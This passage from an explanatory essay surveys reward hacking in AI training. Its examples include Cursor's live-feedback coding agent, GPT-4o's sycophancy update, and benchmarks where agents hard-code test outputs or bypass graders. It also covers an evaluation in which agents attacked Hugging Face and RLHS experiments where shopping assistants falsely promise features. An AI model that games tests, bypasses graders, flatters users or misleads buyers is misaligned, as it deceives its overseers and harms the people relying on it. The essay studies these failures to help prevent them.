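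A rule like the one for Tab could produce this effect, though they don't describe the quirk. Suppose that a question scores 0, and that the user's answer raises the probability of acceptance for the next edit from $p$ to $p'$. Editing at once scores $p-0.25$ on average, while asking first scores $p'-0.25$ over the two turns. Asking first is therefore better however small the increase. An agent that was 90% sure of its edit would gain by asking a question that made it 91% sure, because nothing is deducted for interrupting the user. If a small amount $c$ were deducted for each question, asking would raise the average score only when $p'-p$ was greater than $c$.

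Cursor caught this problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, then changed the reward function until the rate stabilized. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. A stable rate is only a partial check, because an agent could ask needless questions about clear requests, guess at ambiguous ones and still make the usual number of edits. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists separate tests that come closer to measuring what Cursor wants. They check how the model handles ambiguous prompts and whether it avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question.

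Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but that it is also harder for a model to get away with when real users are trying to get things done. In simulation, they say, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition. That is true, but in the two cases they report, the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Users may well have been annoyed by needless questions, yet the reward still favoured asking them, and Cursor found the problem by tracking a different metric.

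Developers can also catch cheating in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an agent had to rebuild a feature removed from a codebase. In one case, the agent found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor found this with automated monitoring tools. Live users help most when they notice a fault the developers weren't looking for.

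### What it means when a user keeps the code

A user who leaves the agent's code in place may be happy with it, or may have decided that it isn't worth fixing. For example, the agent might write a function that works but repeats code from elsewhere in the project. Tidying it would take twenty minutes, and the user has a deadline, so they leave it. A reward based on whether the code stays in place then gives the agent as much credit as it would for a clean solution.

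More generally, the user changes the code if the harm they expect from leaving it outweighs the effort of fixing it. An agent can get more of its code kept by writing better code, but also by making the code's faults harder to notice or the code harder to change. Jackson and colleagues report no sign of this in Composer. The concern is still reasonable, because the programs in Wen and colleagues' study became harder to check under a reward meant only to imitate hurried raters. Users also delete good code when their plans change, but this should be closer to random noise and so do less damage.

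Some replies to the agent are also better evidence than others. Heule and Katz treat a pasted stack trace, the error report a program prints when it crashes, as a reliable sign that the agent failed. It usually is, because it comes from running the code. They also treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. That seems less reliable, since a user who hasn't tested the code may also move on.

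In other ways, these users are better judges than paid raters. They know what they wanted, can run the code in their own project and have to work with the result. For faults that appear quickly, their reactions are probably a better signal than a stranger's ten-minute review. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that is discovered a month later will have counted as a success in training. Cursor could wait longer before scoring each edit, but the data would then come from a version of the model that it had since replaced many times.

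OpenAI had a more visible failure with user feedback in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, but it calls this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the offline tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term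 feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Programmers can notice bad code when it crashes, whereas bad personal advice may please the user for much longer. But in both systems the live comparison relied on reactions much like the ones used in training, so it was poorly suited to reveal what those reactions missed.

### Feedback at the step that went wrong

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer, but they think it will be clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Each piece of feedback will also have to cover many more steps. Composer 2 already handles long tasks by summarizing its progress and continuing from the summaries. Every token in the chain, including the summaries, gets the same final reward.

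Cursor added a way to correct individual steps in Composer 2.5, which it released on May 18, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor calls the method targeted textual feedback and gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist. The agent gets a "Tool not found" error, carries on and makes hundreds of valid calls, so the error has little effect on the final score. The correction works as follows:

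1. Cursor picks out the turn with the bad call and writes a short hint, in this case a reminder with a list of the available tools.
2. It inserts the hint into the context just at that turn and computes the probabilities the model now gives to each possible next token. The missing tool becomes less likely and a valid one more likely.
3. It treats the model with the hint as a teacher and the model without it as a student, and adjusts the student's probabilities for that turn towards the teacher's.

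Training aims to make the model behave as if it had read the hint, even when the hint is absent. If $c$ is the original context and $h$ is the hint, training reduces the difference between the probability distributions $\pi(\cdot \mid c)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid c, h)$, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole run. Wang, Shi and colleagues used a related technique in their rubric experiments.

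This is a form of process-based grading. It can correct a habit that would hardly show up in a user's reaction, and Cursor also applied it to coding style and communication. But a person or program has to find the bad turn and know what would have been better. A missing tool produces an error message that shows where the bad turn is. In the battery report, copying a 2022 sales figure into the 2024 column produces no error message, so a grader would have to find the mistake before writing a hint. The model must also be able to act on the hint, since the teacher is just the same model with the hint added. Cursor doesn't report a comparison of training with and without the hints, so it's unclear how much they contributed to Composer 2.5.

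## Whether longer tasks leave more room for gaming

Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours between user reactions. If evaluation error grows with the length of a task, training on this rarer feedback will reinforce more work that only looks good. Several studies from 2026 measure something close to this effect, but most use automatic graders and test models after training, so they are only indirect evidence about what agents learn from human ratings.

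### Grading with tests the agent never sees

A developer who asks an agent to write a whole database can't read all the code, so the obvious way to grade the work is by the share of automated tests the database passes. But an agent that can see those tests can write code that fits them and does little else. One remedy is to let the agent work with one set of tests and grade it on a hidden set. This is fair only if the instructions cover everything the hidden tests require.

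Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used both kinds of test on 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. For the database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and one hidden test does all three in a single query. The reference solutions pass both sets. The gap between the two pass rates is

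$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

This is an estimate of evaluation error, with the hidden pass rate standing in for the score the work deserves.

Nearly all agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. On tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines. The fit is loose ($R^2 = 0.21$) because some small tasks involve awkward interactions and some large ones divide neatly into modules.

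One of the largest gaps came from the task of writing a C compiler. A search program ran the agent repeatedly and kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but another compiled nothing and instead looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs.

| | Real compiler | Stored outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 43% | 0% |
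| Visible tests passed | 53% | 97% |
| Gap, in points | 10 | 97 |

The search kept the stored outputs because their extra evaluation error (87 points) exceeded the loss in real success (43 points), the condition derived earlier for a worse policy to win. Searching only selects among programs, whereas training changes the model that writes them, but both favor higher scores.

### What the gap is made of

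Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, agents wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider these failures deliberate, although they count them as reward hacking in their measure.

Ordinary bugs can also produce a gap. If each feature works 97% of the time, a query that needs five of them works $0.97^5 = 86\%$ of the time, so a program written without gaming would show a gap of 11 points. Whether the gap comes from bugs or gaming matters for judging the agent, but less for training, since both kinds of program are rewarded in full under the visible score.

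The larger tasks also had fewer tests per line of code. The group with the shortest reference solutions averages 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test for every 96 lines. The group with the longest averages 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or one for every 844 lines. The growing gap may therefore reflect how little of each large program the tests covered, and the study doesn't show what would happen if the number of tests grew in proportion to program size.

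Adding more visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. As the search continued on the same task, the typical gap never closed, and the worst gaps often widened.

More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though even the strongest had some gap. They scored about the same as weaker models on the visible tests and much better on the hidden ones. Most of the failures were in making features work together, which more capable models are probably better at.

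### Why no detected attempt paid in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on even longer tasks, such as building a clone of the chat service Slack. The 20 tasks have time limits of two to ten hours, and the researchers estimate that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and software attempted each task five times, and all succeeded in fewer than 30% of their attempts.

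The researchers then audited all 1,300 runs with the help of a language model. They found attempts at gaming in 13.8% of runs, mostly on tasks that rebuild existing software. In 132 runs (10.2%), the agent submitted work that contained a clear bypass of the grader. None of these runs earned any reward. The rate varied by model, from 26% of GPT-5.5's runs to 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

The two benchmarks differ mainly in which tests set the score. In SpecBench, agents optimise the visible tests, and the hidden ones only measure how much the agents gamed them. In SWE-Marathon, most tasks have visible checks that the agent can use as it works, but the reward depends on stricter hidden ones. Depending on the task, the hidden checks include thousands of tests, comparisons with an existing program's output, speed requirements and audits for shortcuts. For some applications, an AI agent also tries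 out the interface, and the reward is the lower of the two results.

Before using the graders, the developers also checked that a reference solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They had another agent look for ways to cheat, and revised the task if it found one. The stored outputs in SpecBench passed no hidden tests, so they would have earned no credit under this kind of grading either.

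The figure of zero successes needs some caution because the audit may have missed successful bypasses. It relied partly on alarms in the grader, and a bypass that set off an alarm was easy to count and certain to fail. A bypass that left no trace would have been counted as an honest success. Desai and colleagues haven't measured how many they missed and describe their rates as lower bounds. Even if the 132 cases were representative, a true success rate of about 2% could still have produced zero successes.

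Nobody trained an agent on these rewards. Training wouldn't reinforce the bypasses that earned nothing, but it would give the agent many more chances to find weaknesses in the graders, because it learns something about the hidden tests each time it sees its score. *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of tasks that run for at least 12 hours, keeps its hidden tests on a separate system but returns feedback on each submission, because agents need guidance during such long tasks. In training, the reward gives similar feedback over far more attempts. If many hidden graders share a weakness, a policy could learn to exploit it without seeing a test.

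### Length, difficulty and size

Long tasks are usually also hard. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) sorts its tasks by difficulty based on how long models took to solve them. An experiment has to vary length while holding difficulty constant to isolate the effect of length.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on chains of up to seven steps, which they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts. The models rarely took shortcuts in chains of one or two steps. The rate rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off. Longer chains should produce some increase just because they offer more opportunities for shortcuts. If an agent had a 1% chance of taking a shortcut at each step, it would take at least one in 2.0% of two-step chains and 6.8% of seven-step chains.

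But that calculation gives a smooth rise, so it doesn't explain the jump. In all four families of tasks, the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself, and Thaman thinks this is why the rate jumps there. The explanation is plausible, but he ran only five chains of each length per model, so the shape of the curve is uncertain.

He also made harder versions of the steps without changing the available shortcuts. All 13 models took shortcuts more often. o3, for example, went from 11.8% to 19.6%. But the honest solution also became longer, from a median of 12 tool calls to 23. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) separates difficulty from length better by using games. Allowing fewer guesses makes the word game Wordle harder without making it longer, whereas adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle makes it both harder and longer. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty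 for most models and games, which suggests that difficulty matters even when length doesn't increase, though each setting had only ten runs.

Reward hacking doesn't always increase with the size of a task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning assignments, and the rate of reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Extra rows don't necessarily mean more work for the agent, though, since a program processes them. Rates varied more by type of assignment, from 16.3% to 82.5%.

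One of the few experiments on models during training also links reward hacking to task difficulty. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that easier coding problems slowed the growth of reward hacking and made it less common by the end of training. Extending training from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the result, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed reward hacking.

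GRPO could reinforce cheating more strongly on long tasks because it compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight cheats and earns a reward of 1. If the seven honest attempts all fail, the cheating attempt has an advantage of +2.65. If five of the seven succeed, its advantage is only +0.58, and the update also reinforces the honest successes. When honest attempts at a long task nearly always fail, any cheating that fools the grader will get a similarly large advantage.

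Failure may also make cheating more likely within a single run. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going and grows stronger before the model cheats, though one of the paper's tests included only five runs with cheating. A long run leaves more time for failures to accumulate, but a short, impossible task could have the same effect.

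### How wording and grading change the rate

Agents can cheat often even on short tasks. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines challenging assignments with opportunities to cheat, such as a stray file that leads to another candidate's answer. Several of the tasks last an hour at most. The average cheating rate across ten categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

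Small changes in prompt wording had large effects on cheating. In a chess task, the original prompt described the test as a measure of agents' ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which is hopeless without outside help. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to refer to playing "with other players". Cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 games in each condition.

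They also added short reminders to the prompts across all ten categories. The table gives average cheating scores, in percentages.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| With "submit your own work" added | 79.6 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| With "Don't cheat!" added | 58.9 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 17.0 |

A reminder may not have such a lasting effect in training. It can make cheating rarer in the first attempts, so training has less of it to reinforce, but any remaining cheating that earns a high score will still become more common.

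The grader probably matters too, although Phan and colleagues didn't vary it by itself. Some of their graders reject honest work. In one task, the agent has to count the pieces in a jigsaw puzzle, but the checker accepts only a planted number unrelated to the picture. An honest agent fails however well it counts, so the rates may overstate how often agents would cheat under a grader that recognises good work. Thaman did change the grading conditions, by protecting the files used for scoring, checking intermediate steps and limiting what the agent could read. The rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed almost the same, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%.

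On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer ones. They found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. Greater capability therefore doesn't have the same benefit here as in SpecBench. A stronger model may write programs whose parts fit together better, but it may also be more likely to find and use a way to cheat.

An incident in July 2026 showed that agents' interest in how they are graded can have consequences outside a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),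 the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them. This motive is inferred, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A single incident also can't show whether the length of the work contributed.

### Judging a long trajectory

Many tasks have no hidden test to run, so a person or a model has to read the agent's record and judge it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) tested how well reward models and general language models do this. Its benchmark has 1,171 pairs of tool-use trajectories, and the judge must pick the better one in each pair. The best judge was right 70% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. On the hard planning tasks with several rounds of conversation, GPT-5 was right only 46% of the time.

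The judges' accuracy was fairly stable for material under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Such a judge picks the worse trajectory more often than the better one, so training on its verdicts would tend to reinforce worse behaviour.

The decline was steepest for judges that read both trajectories together, which roughly doubles the text. The longest single trajectory is about 30,000 tokens and most are far shorter, so the results above 32,000 tokens probably depend on a small number of pairs. According to Zhang's figures, a typical agent trajectory is at least three times as long as the longest one here.

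Several of the judges' errors were systematic. They tended to rate agents that made unnecessary tool calls above those that answered directly, and to credit an agent for retrying a failed call even when the retry was identical. They also missed cases where the user had changed the request and the agent carried on with the old plan. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to take extra steps whether or not they helped, as it would with the rubric judges that credited added content.

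People might do better or worse than these judges. A panel of language models supplied the benchmark's correct answers, and human annotators checked 291 pairs. The reported agreement between two annotators was substantial, but none of these studies measured how well people maintain their accuracy as the record gets longer.

Checking a fixed number of figures at random catches general carelessness about equally well in long and short reports, but is much less likely to catch an isolated error in a long one. Suppose a rater has time to compare ten figures in a market report with their sources, and picks them at random after the agent has finished. If 5% of the figures are wrong, the rater has about a 40% chance of finding at least one error, whether the report contains 100 figures or 1,000. But if only one figure is wrong, and it ruins the forecast, the chance of finding it is 10% in the shorter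 report and 1% in the longer one. A rater who knows which figures the forecast depends on can do better by checking those, unless the agent can predict which figures will be checked and takes care over only those.

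## Rating advice after its consequences are known

A rater can check the figures in the battery report against its sources, but the sources can't show whether next year's forecast will be right. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the rater has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real consequences is slow, so they use a language model to simulate them during training. They tested the idea on short conversations with a shopping assistant, which are far simpler than a four-hour task.

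### A false promise about a television

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant has a product list that the customer can't see. Televisions A (\$1,860) and C (\$1,438) are both 8K. Television B costs \$1,010, but the list doesn't give its resolution. An assistant trained on ratings collected straight after the conversation says that B is 8K, and the customer buys it. An assistant trained on ratings given after simulated consequences recommends C.

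Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is worth 0.6 to the customer, while B is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't. If there is a 20% chance that B is 8K, its average value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. But a customer who believes the promise expects a value of 1 and rates the assistant accordingly. The false promise then scores 1 and the honest advice 0.6, so training reinforces the promise. This happens because the evaluation error of 1.6 exceeds the 1.2 points of value the customer loses by choosing B over C. If customers rate the assistant after the television arrives, the promise averages −0.6 and training reinforces the honest advice.

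In the CUDA example, the rater couldn't see part of what the agent had done. This customer can read the whole conversation but has to predict what will happen after the purchase, and the assistant's words affect that prediction.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, including what they now believe about the products. Liang and colleagues define the *foresight value* as

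$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether B is 8K, and $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the customer's belief about it. $EU(s,z)$ is the expected total benefit, with later benefits discounted, when a customer with state of mind $z$ acts in world $s$. The assistant can raise this value by changing the belief $b$, even though the television stays the same.

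The *expected hindsight value* replaces the customer's belief with the prediction of a world model $W$, which is a simulator of consequences:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Advice affects what people buy, so the customer's state of mind still matters, but it no longer affects what the television turns out to be.

### What the theorem covers

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far into the future a rater needs to see. They assume that the rater compares two histories that start from the same information and sees what happens for $N$ further steps. The benefit at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 applies to later steps. The rater chooses by the same exponential formula that ordinary reward models use. The probability that they prefer the first history then lies within the range

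$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater picks the better history, and $\Delta R$ is the difference in return over an unlimited future. The term after the ± sign is the most that unseen consequences could change the comparison. It shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so the rater's choices approach those of someone who sees everything.

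The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how quickly this term shrinks. If each step is a day, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the benefit varies by at most one point a day, the term is 99 with no hindsight, 73 after 30 days and 2.5 after a year. Waiting a month therefore guarantees little if important consequences can arrive later.

The theorem also doesn't address manipulation. It treats ordinary RLHF as the case $N=0$, where the rater counts no benefits after the conversation. The customer in the television example does count future benefits, but estimates them wrongly. The argument that hindsight reduces manipulation therefore depends on the two definitions and the experiments.

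### When the simulator is wrong

The theorem assumes that the rater sees what really happened. Liang and colleagues claim that their result also holds when the consequences are predicted by the AI's own model of the world, but the theorem doesn't establish this. They argue that developers can keep the conversation out of that model's prompt. The AI's words then can't affect the predicted consequences of a purchase, so the AI has no incentive to manipulate the prediction.

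That is correct, but the assistant can still gain from mistakes the simulator already makes. If the simulator gives B a probability $q$ of being 8K, a purchase of B scores $2q-1$ on average. This beats the 0.6 for C whenever $q$ is above 80%. Training would then reinforce the false promise, although nothing the assistant said had influenced the simulator. Writing $V(a)$ for the true value of a customer's action $a$ and $\hat V(a)$ for its simulated value, the evaluation error of a piece of advice is

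$$\sum_a \Pr(a \mid \text{advice})\,\big[\hat V(a) - V(a)\big]$$

The advice changes only how likely each action is. That is enough to make the error systematic, because the assistant can learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates.

A simulator that uses the assistant's own model can repeat the assistant's errors. If the model wrongly treats a certain brand as always 8K, the simulated customer will be pleased with the purchase and the mistake will go uncorrected. The rater also sees the conversation, not only the simulated consequences, so flattery could still raise the rating directly.

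### Training on simulated shoppers

No people gave ratings during training. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, and the assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each comparison came from the following procedure:

1. The simulated customer, who has a requirement such as 8K resolution, talks to the assistants of two stores.
2. The customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
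3. A world model predicts the consequence, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The customer says which store gave better service.

For immediate feedback, the researchers left out the third step. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant, used 10,000 for training, and tested the results on 1,200 further scenarios.

They trained the assistants with two methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO updates the policy on answers it has just generated, which a reward model scores as in ordinary RLHF. DPO trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

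The table gives average results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a normalised scale. True utility measures how well the customer's decision served them. In the hindsight rows, customers learned only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
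| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Assistants trained on immediate feedback received nearly perfect ratings but led customers to make bad purchases. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new answers and so finds more ways to please the customer. Hindsight training cut the average rating by more than half, though Liang and colleagues describe ratings as still high. A company that chose between these assistants by customer satisfaction would therefore pick the harmful one.

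The last row is the main evidence for the claim about the AI's own world model. The smaller simulator predicted consequences less accurately, but utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. That is encouraging, but predicting whether a television has a certain feature, as this simulator did, is much easier than predicting next year's battery sales.

In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues also report improvements in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The effects of the shopping training carried over to general tests. On one set of tests of whether a model invents facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback.

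The researchers checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model picked the same store as the majority in all ten and matched people's purchases 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

### What real shoppers thought

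The main human study had 200 participants, recruited online and paid \$1.10 each. They saw a list of products with hidden features and a requirement to meet, and asked an assistant questions chosen from a short menu. Each participant decided whether to buy and gave a first rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, gave a second rating, and chose whether to keep or return the product. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on partial hindsight.

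| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the consequences | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the consequences | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases returned | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same first ratings, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either. First ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other, presumably because customers could rely on what it told them.

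The differences in the later measures are large, but the tiny p-values Liang and colleagues report for them probably overstate the certainty. There were only ten scenarios, and participants in the same scenario read the same pre-written answers, so their responses weren't fully independent. Still, the hindsight assistant did consistently better across scenarios, so the direction of the result is fairly safe. The study didn't include an untrained assistant, so it can't separate the harm of immediate feedback from the benefit of hindsight. It also used assigned requirements and imaginary purchases, and people who have spent their own money may judge bad advice more harshly.

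### What the buyer never finds out

Liang and colleagues report a case where partial hindsight failed. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A (\$950) and B (\$770) have them, but the list doesn't show whether C (\$584) does. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claims that C has adjustable racks. The one trained on partial hindsight says that only A qualifies, and the customer pays \$180 more than necessary.

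This customer gets adjustable racks and is satisfied. Partial hindsight shows customers only how their own purchase turned out, so the rating doesn't reflect the cheaper alternative. With full information about every product, which the researchers call *oracle hindsight*, the customer would have noticed the cheaper one. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so their ratings would not have penalized an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase.

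Real consequences also don't show what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. If a battery company follows a report's advice to stay out of Italy, it will never see the sales it would have made there. An agent rated in hindsight may therefore get higher ratings by recommending options whose failures are visible only by comparison with something the company didn't try.

### Consequences that take months

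An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* presented the theory as a case for simply delaying human feedback. Waiting avoids the simulator's mistakes, but the feedback may be out of date by the time it can be used for training. Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours, so feedback that arrived after 30 days would concern a model about 144 cycles old. Late feedback can also favour agents that plan further ahead, which carries its own risks.

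Real results are noisy too, because they depend on much more than the advice. Suppose a good report leads to a successful decision 60% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level), a developer would need nearly 400 decisions based on each kind of report. This noise averages out over enough cases, but few companies make hundreds of similar market decisions. Simulation can supply as many cases as the developer wants, but the developer then has to rely on the simulator.

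### Whether outcomes are harder to flatter than people

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally for training on outcomes rather than approval. They want developers to judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds and a medical recommendation by the patient's health. A policy can raise its approval by producing whatever raters like. They argue that a result "cannot be flattered," so the policy can exploit only the gap between the result and the way someone measures it.

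They suggest three ways to narrow this gap. Developers can choose the measure before the AI produces anything, so that no one can pick a favourable one afterwards. Developers can also check the process, for example whether the system gathered the right facts. For forecasts, they can use a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters can expect their best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

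A common example of such a rule is the squared error. If a forecaster reports probability $q$ for an event whose real probability is $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q=p$. If battery sales have a 70% chance of passing a target, an honest forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 95% has an average penalty of 0.27. A hurried rater might prefer the report with the 95% forecast. If the company waits for the sales figures, the scoring rule favors the honest forecast instead.

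The second term, $p(1-p)$, is the expected penalty that remains when the forecast is honest. An agent that can influence events can reduce it by making them more predictable, whether or not that is good for the company. Raising the chance that sales pass the target from 70% to 95% would cut the penalty from 0.21 to 0.05, and the company would welcome the change. But an agent that persuaded the company to leave the market could forecast a miss with complete confidence and receive no penalty.

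An agent with access to the records could also alter them, for example by editing the company's sales spreadsheet to make a bad forecast look right. This would undermine hindsight ratings too, because the rater sees only a record of what happened. The shopping assistant couldn't do this because it had no way to change a television or the message that revealed the television's features. Developers could protect simulated consequences by keeping the simulator out of the agent's reach. They could also reward approval given before results exist, so that the agent would gain nothing by altering the results later.

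Kazeev and Phan accept that useful outcomes can be scarce and that measures can be gamed. Where nobody can observe the outcome, they recommend proxies that correlate with it. This brings back the original difficulty, because a correlation in today's data may not hold once agents are trained to improve the proxy. Someone must also decide which outcome counts. For educational advice it could be earnings or independence, and they would choose based on the user's goal.

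The objection they take most seriously is that a lie can lead to a good outcome. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits may persuade a patient to keep taking it, and a system graded only on health would learn to exaggerate. In the shopping example, C is the right television, and an assistant might get hesitant customers to buy it by falsely saying it is almost sold out. The customers would be happy with it afterwards, so hindsight ratings would reinforce the lie.

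Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on how the system may pursue outcomes, and no amount of success makes up for a breach. They suggest enforcing it by checking whether the confidence a model expresses matches its internal probabilities. The principle seems right, but they give no experiment showing that such checks work during training. The check might also miss the dishwasher case if the model left out the cheaper product.

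### Hindsight for agents on long tasks

Experiments that apply hindsight ratings to agents on long tasks are hard to find. Several 2026 papers on such agents use the word "hindsight" differently, to mean dividing credit among steps once the final reward is known. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model itself judge which actions helped after a successful outcome. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) considers which early actions an agent would choose if it knew how the task would end.

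*RELACE* (2026) measures something similar without generating new actions. For each action the agent took, it compares the probability the model assigns to that action given what the agent had seen at that step with the probability when the final observation is added. It uses the change to estimate the action's credit. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the full record to pick out the actions behind a failure and corrects only those. On two tests of tool use, this beat feedback at every turn by up to 13.6 percentage points on average, and each training step took less than half the time.

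These methods could complement hindsight ratings. If a company learned after a year that the battery forecast had failed, the methods might help trace the failure to the sales figure in the wrong column. But like other ways of dividing credit among steps, they can't correct a mistaken final reward.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture the causes in a long process with many stages. For the battery report, the simulator would have to predict how managers respond to twenty pages of advice, then how competitors and customers react. It might also need to read the report to do this, and the agent's wording could then influence its predictions. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt was supposed to prevent that influence.

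## A software-writing AI judged by what happens after release

A company that doesn't trust a simulator can wait for real consequences instead. Software suits this well, because a new release starts to succeed or fail within minutes and evidence keeps arriving for months. But training on the later evidence also extends the period over which an agent's choices can affect its reward. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that most of AI's power will come from systems with only short-term goals. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that a firm trying to stop such a system from cheating could end up giving it long-term goals.

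### Early reports and late findings

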